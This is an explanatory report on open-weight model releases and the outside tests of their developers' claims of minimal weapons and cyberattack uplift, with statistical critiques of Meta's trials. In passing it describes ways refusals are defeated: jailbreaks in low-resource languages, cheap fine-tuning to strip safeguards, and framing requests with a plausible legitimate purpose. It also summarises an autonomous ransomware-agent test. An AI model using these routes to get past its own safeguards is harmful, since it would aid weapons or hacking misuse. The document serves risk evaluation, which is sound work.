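# No-uplift assurances for Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and what outside tests found

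## What a no-uplift assurance claims and what can test it

A large language model generates text from a prompt using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that its developer sets through training. Many developers keep the weights on their own machines and let the public use the model through a website or a paid interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model in July 2024, followed by the Chinese company DeepSeek with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025.

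Each release put a capable model within reach of anybody with the hardware, including people who might want help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. Meta and OpenAI responded to that concern with a no-uplift assurance, which is a developer's statement that releasing a model gives attackers little or no extra ability. Uplift means how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with what they already had, usually the internet. The assurance is an empirical claim, so evidence can count against it. But a test can reflect badly on a model without being evidence against the assurance, so much of the difficulty in reading these cases is working out which claim a result bears on.

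### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that hosts its own model can limit misuse by reading requests, closing accounts, retraining the model against new attacks, or running a hosted filter, which is a check that the service places around the model and that the downloaded weights do not contain. These measures all depend on the model running on machines the developer controls. Once someone else has a copy, nobody else sees their prompts, and releasing a corrected version does not change the copies already downloaded. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after release, determined attackers could fine-tune the models (train them further on examples of their own choosing) to get past the refusals, and that OpenAI could not add protections or revoke access.

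Meta published a filter alongside its model called Llama Guard 3, a separate, much smaller model that classifies prompts and answers as violating or acceptable. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta recommended that cloud companies hosting Llama 3 run it with the model. They may well do so, but someone who downloads the weights to misuse them can leave the filter out.

The word "safeguards" covers both such filters and the refusals trained into the model itself. The refusals come with the download, but further training can remove them. Safeguard removal means altering the weights so that the model no longer refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, reduced the refusal rates of OpenAI's gpt-oss to near 0% on unsafe prompts while keeping its general abilities. An assurance about an open-weight model therefore has to cover altered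 copies as well as the released one, and hold even against techniques invented after release.

### What each developer said at release

- July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B: Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had found no significant uplift in planning chemical or biological attacks and insignificant uplift in cyberattacks, and it judged the added chemical and biological risk low.
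- January 2025, DeepSeek-R1: DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) a late round of training meant to make the model both helpful and harmless, and gave no uplift assurance.
- August 2025, gpt-oss: OpenAI stated that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stayed below its "High capability" level in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity even after OpenAI had trained it as an attacker might, and that the release was unlikely to advance significantly what open-weight models could do in biology.

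Meta and OpenAI gave different assurances. Meta compared people using Llama with people using the internet alone. OpenAI's statement was about High capability, the level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks, at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. Wallace and colleagues explain that in biology, a model reaches that level only if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get without it, towards creating a known biological threat. A model could therefore provide some uplift without reaching High capability.

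OpenAI's other statement is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that of the tools already available, and it compares OpenAI's release with rival open-weight models. A dangerous model can add little marginal risk if an equally dangerous one is already available. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could make open-weight models very dangerous without any single release standing out. They recommend that developers consider absolute risk too.

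DeepSeek made no claim about uplift, so outside tests of R1 can only show how the model behaves and how capable it is, compared with Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss, whose developers did make such claims. The R1 results also matter for gpt-oss, because OpenAI used a later version of R1 as one of its comparisons when assessing marginal risk.

### Refusal, capability and help to a person

It takes different tests to find out whether the model refuses, what it can do once it no longer refuses, and whether that helps a person cause harm. A result on one of these questions can leave the others unanswered.

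To test refusal, the tester sends a model harmful requests and counts how many it answers. Meta calls the share answered the violation rate and reports it with the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests the model refuses. A model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero but would be useless. The tester then tries jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, without changing its weights. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests the model answers under attack. It depends on which requests the tester picked, how many attempts each one got, and what the grader counted as an answer, so rates from different studies are rarely comparable.

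An answer may also be useless. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's red team, the staff who attacked Llama 3 before release, could get violating answers by writing requests in languages with little safety training data, but that the answers were often poor enough to limit their real use to an attacker. A grader who checks only whether the model refused would count those answers as successful attacks.

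Testers have to remove a model's refusals before they can measure what it can do, because otherwise the test measures only refusal. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-form questions about biological threats. Wallace and colleagues attribute the score to refusals, so it doesn't show how much biology the model contains. They also criticize the developers of earlier open-weight models for estimating harm by how often the model declined unsafe prompts, because those rates describe the released version and a determined attacker will use a modified one.

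Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do, and removing refusals is only the first step. The evaluator may also change the prompts, add a web browser, let the model try a problem many times, or train it on the subject. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so a low score is only a minimum, and the model may be capable of more. This matters more for open weights than for a hosted model, because attackers have unlimited time to improve on the evaluator's elicitation.

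Most capability tests in this field are proxy evaluations, harmless tests of a skill that a harmful task would need. In one that OpenAI used, the model is given a published laboratory protocol with an error inserted, along with a description of the failed result, and must find the fix. Failure on a proxy supports a firmer conclusion than success does. If the model lacks the skill even after serious elicitation, that is decent evidence that it cannot carry out the harmful task on its own. If it has the skill, it may still fail at some other step. Wallace and colleagues write that a good performance on their cybersecurity exercises does not guarantee High capability, while a poor one strongly indicates that key skills are missing.

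Uplift involves a person, so the direct test of it does too. The experimenter gives one group the internet and another group the internet plus the model, sets both the same task or a safe stand-in for it, and compares:

uplift = success rate with the model and the internet − success rate with the internet alone

Meta's planning trial for chemical and biological attacks had this form. OpenAI's fine-tuning test instead measured models on benchmarks, partly against human experts, and OpenAI inferred from the scores what the models could do for an attacker. That inference may be sound, but the test did not check it directly.

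A successful jailbreak refutes a claim about refusals. If a developer says its model reliably declines requests about weapons and someone gets it to comply in 80 of 100 cases, the claim is false. The same result doesn't refute a no-uplift assurance, which is a claim that the answers, once obtained, help little more than a web search would. To refute that, a critic has to show that the answers are good and that people do better with them.

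An important exception arises if the volunteers in an uplift trial used a model with its safeguards intact, and it refused to help many of them. The trial would then show no uplift partly because of the safeguards, and a jailbreak or a cheap way to remove them would undercut the result. Anyone reading a report of "no uplift" should check which version of the model the participants used.

### Two invented models

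In this made-up example, two developers release open-weight models, A and B, with equally thorough refusal training, but model B has learned far more laboratory biology. An outside group downloads and jailbreaks both models, then removes their safeguards and runs a trial. In the trial, 40 novices use the internet alone, and 40 others use the internet and one of the altered models.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
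|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, as released | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Harmful requests refused under a jailbreak | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Harmful requests refused after safeguard removal | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Harmless laboratory questions answered correctly (trained biologists: 40) | 15 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Novices who complete a safe stand-in task, internet alone | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
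| Novices who complete it, internet and altered model | 4 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Models A and B have the same refusal figures, including a 60% attack success rate for the jailbreak. With their safeguards removed, model A answers nearly every harmful request with fluent but mostly wrong text, while model B gives answers that would often pass an expert's review. In the trial, novices succeed 25% of the time with B and 10% without it, an uplift of 15 percentage points. If both developers had issued a no-uplift assurance, the trial would support A's and count against B's.

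The result counts less clearly against B's, because with groups of 40, the gap between 4 successes and 10 falls short of the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. B's developer could run this same trial and truthfully report "no significant uplift" about a model that had multiplied the novices' success rate by two and a half. The phrase means that the trial did not detect an effect, and a small trial can miss quite large effects.

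Marginal risk is measured against what people can already get, including other open-weight models. If a third model, already downloadable, gets 9 novices in 40 through the task, B adds one success in 40, even though its uplift over the internet is unchanged. The laboratory score alone would not have been enough to establish any of this. If the task had depended on steady hands and practice at the bench, the novices might have stayed at 4 in 40 despite B's 55 correct answers.

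### What makes an evaluation "outside"

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent when evaluators use their own judgement about methods and interpretation, and publish, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests and keep evaluating over time. In practice, independence depends on who chose the tests, who paid, who could veto publication, and whether the work came before or after release.

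The least independent kind of test is one that a developer runs on its own model, even when it brings in specialists to help with the design or grading, as Meta did. OpenAI went somewhat further with gpt-oss. Before release, it engaged METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its fine-tuning method. It showed them a draft and some non-public details and held a one-hour question session. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that they had marked as highly urgent. Their advice changed some of the tests, but OpenAI chose the reviewers, decided which advice to take and published the account of the process. SecureBio also ran its own evaluations on a fine-tuned version of the model, but OpenAI has not released that version, so no later group can repeat them on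 the same weights.

Readers usually can't tell whether the developer had a veto under such arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers that share non-public information with assessors mostly do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper sorts audits into four levels of assurance, based on how much the auditor has to take the company's word, and places the best current practice at the lowest level. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on the scope of external evaluations or on how assessors should disclose the results.

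Open weights remove part of this difficulty. A university group can download the model, pick its own tests and publish without asking anyone, and the developer cannot punish an unwelcome finding by cutting off access. The group still needs funding and hardware. Adan and colleagues consider that a philanthropic grant leaves control of the resources with the evaluator, while credits from a provider do so only in part, since the provider can withdraw them. Meta ran Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision on sixteen high-end processors across two machines, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor. The attacker whom Wallace and colleagues set out to simulate has a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Few outside groups can spend that much, so their capability tests will tend to understate what a rich attacker could get.

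The most independent tests of an open-weight model come after its release, when the results can inform later decisions but can't reverse the release itself. A test can prevent a release only if it finishes beforehand, while the developer still decides who has access to the model.

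## Llama 3.1 405B: the trial of chemical and biological attack planning

Meta tested its chemical and biological assurance in an experiment with human participants. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the experiment in five paragraphs, which give a fair amount of detail about the design and very little about the results.

### Six hours to write a plan

Meta put participants into teams of two. Low-skill teams had no formal training, while moderate-skill teams had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each team had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. The scenarios covered acquiring, producing, weaponizing and delivering an agent, and Meta wanted plans detailed enough to address restricted materials, laboratory work and the risk of getting caught.

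The control teams had only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, which Meta had connected to a document retrieval system, tools for running code and calculations, and a web search that could read PDFs. Meta had loaded the retrieval system with hundreds of relevant scientific papers found by keyword search.

Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning graded the four stages of each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and likelihood of success. To reduce bias and differences between graders, Meta used a Delphi process, in which experts give their judgements, see each other's and revise their own. It then combined the stage scores into one score per plan.

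Meta reports "no significant uplift" from Llama 3 when it compared all the Llama teams with the control teams. The result was the same when it analyzed Llama 3.1 405B and the smaller 70B model separately, and when it analyzed chemical and biological scenarios separately. After reviewing the results with weapons specialists, Meta judged there to be a low risk that releasing the models would increase the danger of chemical or biological attacks.

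Meta rightly compared the Llama teams with teams that had only the internet. It also gave the Llama teams more than most people would have set up for themselves, including a library of papers that the control teams did not get. If the Llama teams had done better, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the library might have been the cause. But the extra help makes a null result more reassuring than it would be if the teams had only had a chat window.

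The trial went no further than a written plan. A real attacker could spend months on the project, and a plan that a panel of experts rates highly may still fail in the laboratory. Meta also recruited nobody above moderate skill, so the trial did not test how much Llama might help a trained biologist.

### What Meta left out

Meta does not give the number of teams, either in total or in each arm, though it gives the size of its cyberattack study (62 volunteers) in the same part of the paper. It also doesn't report average scores, the size or direction of the difference between the arms, a confidence interval or a p-value. The published sentence is consistent with the Llama teams scoring slightly worse than the control teams, about the same, or a good deal better by an amount that the trial was too small to distinguish from chance.

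Meta writes that a preliminary study included a "robust power analysis", which showed that the sample was large enough. A power analysis calculates how likely a trial is to detect an effect of a given size. A sample large enough to detect a huge effect can be far too small to detect a moderate one, so the claim means little without the effect size Meta assumed, which Meta doesn't state.

Other gaps matter less but would be easy to fill. Meta doesn't say whether it assigned teams to the two conditions at random, or whether the graders knew which plans came from Llama teams. It recruited people at two skill levels, but its examples of subgroup results don't include skill level. It also doesn't describe how good the plans were. If every plan in both arms was hopeless, "low risk" would be a reasonable conclusion even with some uplift, but the same null result would be much less reassuring if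 several control teams had produced workable plans.

Secrecy may explain some of this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence from safety assessments on biological weapons stays confidential to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to withhold the scenarios and the plans, but it's harder to see how publishing the number of teams, or a confidence interval around a pooled score, would help anyone carry out an attack.

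### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A real effect can fall short of statistical significance when too few people take part, as with the invented model B.

How large an effect can escape depends mostly on the size of the trial. Suppose two arms have the same number of teams, and measure the difference between their average scores in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores vary from team to team. For a trial that uses the 5% threshold and has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest difference it can reliably detect is roughly:

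smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ teams per arm)

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% chance of detection. The table applies the formula to three trial sizes invented for illustration, which are not estimates of how many teams Meta had.

| Teams in each arm | Smallest detectable difference | Share of control teams that an average Llama team would then outscore |
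|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 1.0 standard deviation | 84% |
| 30 | about 0.7 | 76% |
| 100 | about 0.4 | 66% |

If Llama had no effect, the last column would read 50%. A trial with 15 teams per arm can reliably detect an effect only if Llama lifts the average team above five-sixths of the teams without it. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, which most people would call useful, researchers running a trial of that size would find "no significant uplift" about seven times in ten.

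A confidence interval would show which effect sizes the trial could not rule out. If, for example, 15 Llama teams beat 15 control teams by 0.4 standard deviations, the 95% interval would run from about −0.3 to 1.1, which includes both no effect and a very large one.

The subgroup results are less reassuring than they seem because each uses only part of the sample. The trial had 30 control teams and 30 Llama teams, 15 of which used the 405B model, so a comparison for the 405B alone could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. If biological scenarios made up half the total, restricting the comparison to them would raise that threshold to about 1.25. Pooling the two models enlarges the sample but can dilute the effect. If the 405B model gave an uplift of 0.8 standard deviations and the 70B gave none, the average across both would be 0.4, and detecting that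 reliably would take about 100 teams per arm.

Trials of attack planning from that period could be very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, tabulates earlier uplift studies. One was a randomized biological exercise from 2024 that had 15 teams and reported no significant uplift (p = 0.64). A trial with 15 teams split as evenly as possible between two groups can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Meta's trial may have been several times larger, but readers have no way to know.

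A developer can show that uplift is small, rather than merely fail to find it, by deciding in advance how much uplift would be worrying and then checking that the whole confidence interval lies below that level. This takes more participants and requires the developer to state how much uplift it considers acceptable. Meta did not report such a test. Its "low risk" judgement may well be right, but the published statistics aren't enough to establish it, so readers have to trust the specialists who saw the rest of the evidence.

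### Which version of Llama the teams used

Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group that was promoting its own model law on advanced AI, raised a different objection. Its *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) argues that, "as far as we can tell", Meta had tested only the safest version of the model, the one trained to refuse dangerous requests. The group was relying on the published paper and found no sign that Meta had repeated the biological test on a copy without refusals. It also pointed out that researchers had removed the refusals from the earlier Llama 2 for about $200.

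The teams probably used a model that had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Meta writes only that they used "Llama 3 models" with various tools, and doesn't mention an altered copy. It trained its models to use tools and to refuse in the same late stage, so a model that could search the web and run code had most likely been through safety training too. Meta could have prepared a special version that used tools but didn't refuse, but it would have had good reason to say so, because that would have made its result much stronger.

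It is less clear how much refusals would have hindered the teams. On Meta's own benchmark, the 405B model gave violating answers about indiscriminate weapons too rarely for the test to measure the rate, so a team that asked outright for help with a weapon would probably not have got it. But the rate at which the model refused harmless requests in that category was also too low to measure. Much of an attack plan is ordinary science and logistics, and a team that split its problem into innocent-looking questions might have got most of them answered. Meta doesn't report how often the model refused the teams.

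If refusals did block many requests, the null result is weak evidence of what someone could do with Llama after removing them. The trial might have shown no uplift because Llama lacked the knowledge to help, or because it had the knowledge but refused. Only a lack of knowledge would still limit the model after someone altered its weights to stop the refusals.

Meta could have separated the two by adding a third arm that used a copy of the model without refusals. The table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes a trial of roughly this design, which the AI company Anthropic also ran in 2024, with 30 experts in three arms. It tested Claude 3 in its usual form and in a "helpful-only" form, without the training to avoid harm, and again found no significant uplift. The method was therefore known at the time, and Anthropic used it for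 a model whose weights it did not release. OpenAI later went further with gpt-oss by training a copy as an attacker might.

### RAND's dialogues with Llama 3.1 405B

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reported conversations in which they asked Llama 3.1 405B and two closed models, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for guidance on making a live virus capable of causing disease. They judged that all three models gave accurate instructions. They concluded that models of that generation could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, a conclusion that seems to contradict Meta's directly.

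Most of the argument in Brent and McKelvey's preprint concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words. They say safety assessments underestimate the danger because they assume that biological weapons depend on such knowledge. Specialists have long found that assumption reassuring. On this view, a recipe is not enough, because a beginner will not know how healthy cells should look or why a step has failed, and a chatbot can only supply more text. Brent and McKelvey also criticize benchmarks that overlook the help AI can give to people who already have some skill.

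Their case against the assumption starts by breaking tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities, each of which they argue can be described in words, according to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the full paper by a writer at the University of Virginia. Once somebody has described a skill, it is no longer tacit, and a language model may be able to pass it on. The commentary adds that they devote a chapter to the Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but taught himself enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. They argue that what he did was more complex than the laboratory work used with animal viruses, so if he could learn it from text, others could learn virology from text that the models can write.

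The example weakens the claim that hands-on training is indispensable, but it is awkward evidence of uplift. Breivik carried out his attack in 2011 with the internet and no language model. If the internet was enough for him, any uplift from Llama has to be measured against a higher baseline. He is also a single case, known because he succeeded. An unknown number of others may have tried something similar and failed because they lacked hands-on skill.

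The dialogues have no control group either. Brent and McKelvey did not compare people using Llama with people using a search engine, so they cannot say how much the model added. They judged the quality of the answers, and nobody had to carry out the work. They also knew enough to ask good questions and recognise a good reply, and a novice may not. Their finding is therefore compatible with Meta's, at least in principle, since a determined reader might have put together the same instructions from published papers.

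The paper weakens one possible defence of Meta's trial, that Llama 3.1 405B didn't know enough biology to be useful. If Brent and McKelvey judged its answers correctly, it knew a fair amount. They also argue that people can persuade models to help by giving a plausible legitimate purpose. This suggests that Meta's teams could have got round the model's refusals without altering the model, but only if they thought of this approach within their six hours.

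Others doubted that access to such information mattered much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviews the evidence then available and finds no meaningful increase in risk from language models compared with the internet alone. It stresses that an attacker needs more than information, and must also make, test and release something physical. Brent and McKelvey would presumably answer that a model can describe those steps too. Reading transcripts could not settle the disagreement, which is about what people manage to do with a model's answers.

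### Outside tests of what the model knew

Shanghai AI Lab, in China, was the only outside group covered here that measured Llama 3.1 405B's scientific ability against other models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the lab tested 18 models, including the 405B, for dangerous capabilities. The biology tests measured whether models could find errors in laboratory protocols, had hazardous knowledge, and refused to share it. The lab sorted risks into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. It reported that it could not rule out the yellow zone for most of the models in biology and chemistry, and that firmer claims would need more detailed work.

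That conclusion is about the models as a group, and "cannot rule out" is a cautious phrase. But Shanghai AI Lab left the question open because it lacked decisive evidence, whereas Meta found no significant effect and concluded that the risk was low.

In the lab's general scores, the 405B got 54.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 50.0%, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 got 69.7%, and OpenAI's o4-mini got 77.8%. The 405B was close to the closed models of its generation and well behind the reasoning models that appeared within the following year, which work through a problem at length before answering.

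The evidence in biology changed with those newer models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes a test by the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio on which several advanced models beat most expert virologists at troubleshooting practical laboratory work. Many people had thought of this kind of knowledge as tacit. OpenAI also tests for it, using multiple-choice questions that only people with hands-on experience should be able to answer. If the correct answer can be printed as an option, the knowledge can be put into words, and to that extent the benchmarks support Brent and McKelvey's view. They don't show whether a model with high scores helps a beginner in the laboratory, which a group in Massachusetts tried to find out in the summer of 2025.

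### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The researchers switched off the companies' safety classifiers, which would have blocked some requests. Participants worked alone, without an instructor or protocols, on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

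Hong and colleagues' trial did not include Llama, and it measured laboratory work, whereas Meta measured planning, so it can't confirm or refute Meta's claim. It is still a useful comparison because the researchers published the figures that Meta left out.

Their main measure, fixed in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). Like Meta, they found no significant uplift. But the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Taking 6.6% as the baseline, the success rate with models could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. The data are therefore compatible with models greatly reducing a novice's chance of success or more than doubling it.

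The trial was this imprecise because so few people finished the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete them, and a trial with about 75 people per arm would have had a 90% chance of detecting that gap. The tasks turned out to be much harder. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The team's power analysis had been far too optimistic. Meta also ran a power analysis before its trial, but readers of its paper can't check whether that one was too optimistic as well.

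Hong and colleagues then looked for smaller signs of help. The model group did better than the internet group on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

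To combine these results, the researchers fitted one statistical model to all the tasks. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result, apparently by coincidence.) They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. This estimate deserves less weight than the main measure because they chose the method after seeing how few people had finished, but it still gives a very different summary of the same experiment from "no significant uplift".

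The trial also gives mixed evidence on the importance of tacit knowledge. Experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves. That favours Brent and McKelvey's view that hands-on training is dispensable. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching somebody do the work helps and that text is a poor substitute. Participants got much less out of the models when assembling DNA, where the obstacle was wrong information rather than manual skill. The models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice.

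This result indirectly supports Meta's assurance about Llama 3.1 405B. The participants could use o4-mini and several stronger models, and o4-mini was far ahead of the 405B on science questions in the Shanghai scores. If those models gave novices only modest help in the laboratory, the 405B would probably not have given them more. But Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst case, because they excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and gave participants only four hours of training in using the models.

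### Larger effects on a screen, and a larger trial

Planning an attack is more like answering questions at a computer than growing cells, and the evidence on computer-based tasks has changed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reviews the controlled studies. Those with earlier models mostly had results similar to Meta's. An OpenAI test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild and non-significant benefit, and a RAND exercise found no significant difference in the quality of attack plans. A 2026 study gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and found that those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone. The effect was large enough to detect with only 57 novices, fewer than half as many as in the laboratory trial.

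Both that study and Hong's trial included o3 and Claude Opus 4, so a difference in models can't easily explain why one found a large effect and the other a small one. The difference in tasks is a likelier reason. Meta's trial was screen-based, so the large effect makes it harder to assume that its null result on planning will last. It doesn't show that Meta was wrong in July 2024, since the 405B was a weaker model and that study's tasks were not attack plans. The review also suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can check the answers. If so, the results for Meta's moderate-skill teams would be the most relevant, but Meta did not publish them separately.

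*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports by far the largest trial of this sort. The researchers randomly assigned 527 teams to three arms, and 67 experts graded the results without knowing which arm they came from. The researchers compared uplift with a threshold, not just with zero. Uplift was below the threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons, and biology was the area of least concern. If the teams were evenly divided, each arm had about 175, enough to detect a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations before any correction for multiple tests.

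## Llama 3.1 405B: the cyberattack studies

Meta published far more about its cyberattack tests than about its chemical and biological trial. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* describes how Meta recruited its volunteers, what they had to do and what might have skewed the result. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta said the volunteer study showed "insignificant uplift" over the open internet. Meta also tested whether the model could attack a computer by itself and whether it could trick simulated people into compromising their security.

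### An hour without Llama, then an hour with it

The volunteers were 62 Meta employees. Half were experts, with professional hacking experience, a record in hacking competitions or a relevant qualification. The other 31, whom Meta called novices, were technical staff without that background, though all could use a Linux terminal. Each volunteer had an hour to break into a practice computer with a search engine to help. After a pause of five to ten minutes, they had another hour to break into a different computer, with both a search engine and Llama 3.1 405B in a chat window. Meta did not tell them which model it was.

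Both computers came from Hack The Box, a website where people practise hacking legally. Meta divided a break-in into four phases: scanning the target to see what it was running, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control. Volunteers timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports using a record of what they had typed.

| Change in the hour with Llama | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
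|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s less | 1 min 44 s less |
| p-value for the difference in phase completion | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The novices completed 32 of 124 possible phases without Llama and 39 of 124 with it, or about 1.0 and 1.3 phases per person. No novice took full control of a computer in either hour. The time savings cover only phases that the same person completed in both hours, so they leave out any phase that someone completed only with Llama's help.

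Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster with the model and 22 said it had reduced their mental effort. But how highly volunteers rated the model barely correlated with how much faster they worked with it. The experts were less impressed, and one said the model was good at judging possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits.

Neither group's change was statistically significant. As with the biological trial, an effect could still be real, and here Meta acknowledges that the study could detect only large effects and that the sample was smaller than it wanted. In the appendix to *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta concludes that it could not tell whether the novices' gain came from Llama, chance or some unmeasured bias. "Insignificant uplift" is a much more confident summary of the same data, at least to readers who take "insignificant" to mean "small".

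### What could have skewed the comparison

Every volunteer worked without Llama first, so the comparison mixes two effects:

change between the hours = effect of Llama + effect of going second

The novices completed seven more phases in the second hour than in the first, but the study can't show how much of that difference was due to Llama. Llama's effect would be only two phases if practice alone would have raised the count by five, but twelve if tiredness would have lowered it by five.

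Meta says going second might have helped because volunteers had already warmed up and could reuse techniques from the first hour. It also says the second hour might have gone worse for other reasons. Some sessions overran, so people with meetings to get to may have felt rushed. One volunteer waited for the model's long answers to finish because they thought the observers would want the complete text. The experts' slight decline suggests that practice did not give everybody a large boost, but experts had less to learn from an easy first target.

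Meta used a different target computer in each hour, because by the second hour volunteers would already have known part of the way into the first one. One computer might have been easier to break into, so Meta randomly assigned half of each group to start with each, which should roughly cancel out any difference in difficulty. Meta could also have controlled for the order of the hours by giving half the volunteers Llama first. Some of them would have carried what they learned from Llama into the hour without it, but Meta could still have compared the two halves on their first hour alone.

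Using Meta's own staff could also bias the result either way. A true beginner might gain more from the model than a technical employee, or might be unable to follow its advice. Real attackers could spend weeks learning to get good answers from it, whereas the volunteers had an hour and no guidance. Of the 85 people Meta scheduled, 23 did not complete both hours, which could bias the result if they differed from those who did. An outage forced seven of the experts to do their hour with Llama on a later day, when they were rested and had had time to study.

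Both targets were among the easiest on Hack The Box, so the study doesn't show how much Llama would help someone attack a well-defended system. The evidence can't rule out a moderate improvement, but a dramatic one is unlikely, because a model that turned novices into competent hackers would probably have helped at least one of the 31 get through an easy target.

### Llama as an autonomous attacker

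A model that could break into computers by itself would be useful to criminals even if it gave the volunteers little help. Meta tested for this ability with a simulated ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The four phases were network reconnaissance, identifying vulnerabilities, exploiting them, and acting on the compromised machine. The model wrote a command, a program ran it on the attacking computer and sent back the output, and the cycle repeated 100 times. The target was a Windows server that Meta had set up with known weaknesses. Meta also gave the model five leaked passwords, one of which was genuine.

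Meta ran the test 20 times with the 70B model and 23 times with the 405B. Both models were good at finding open ports and running services, and moderately good at identifying vulnerabilities. Every attempt to exploit a vulnerability failed, and neither model managed to keep access to a machine or damage it. Meta concluded that attackers were unlikely to succeed with autonomous agents based on Llama 3.

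Zero successes in 23 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 12%, and a rate that high would matter to a criminal who could automatically attack thousands of machines. The true rate was probably well below that, because the model failed to write any working exploit commands and so was not close to succeeding. But all the runs used the same target and the same simple agent, so they are weak evidence about what a better-equipped attacker could do.

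The agent was a single copy of the model, instructed to act as an expert attacker. Meta tried three versions of the instructions and kept the most successful. The attacking computer had a standard set of hacking tools, but Meta didn't prompt the model to reason step by step or plan ahead, train it on hacking, or build a more elaborate agent around it. Meta acknowledges that skilled attackers who did these things might get further. It also cites Google's Naptime project, which built an agent for finding and exploiting software flaws and improved ChatGPT and Gemini models' results on the previous edition of Meta's benchmark by up to 20 times. That figure isn't a reliable guide to how much a network attack would improve, but it shows that a basic setup can greatly understate what a model can do.

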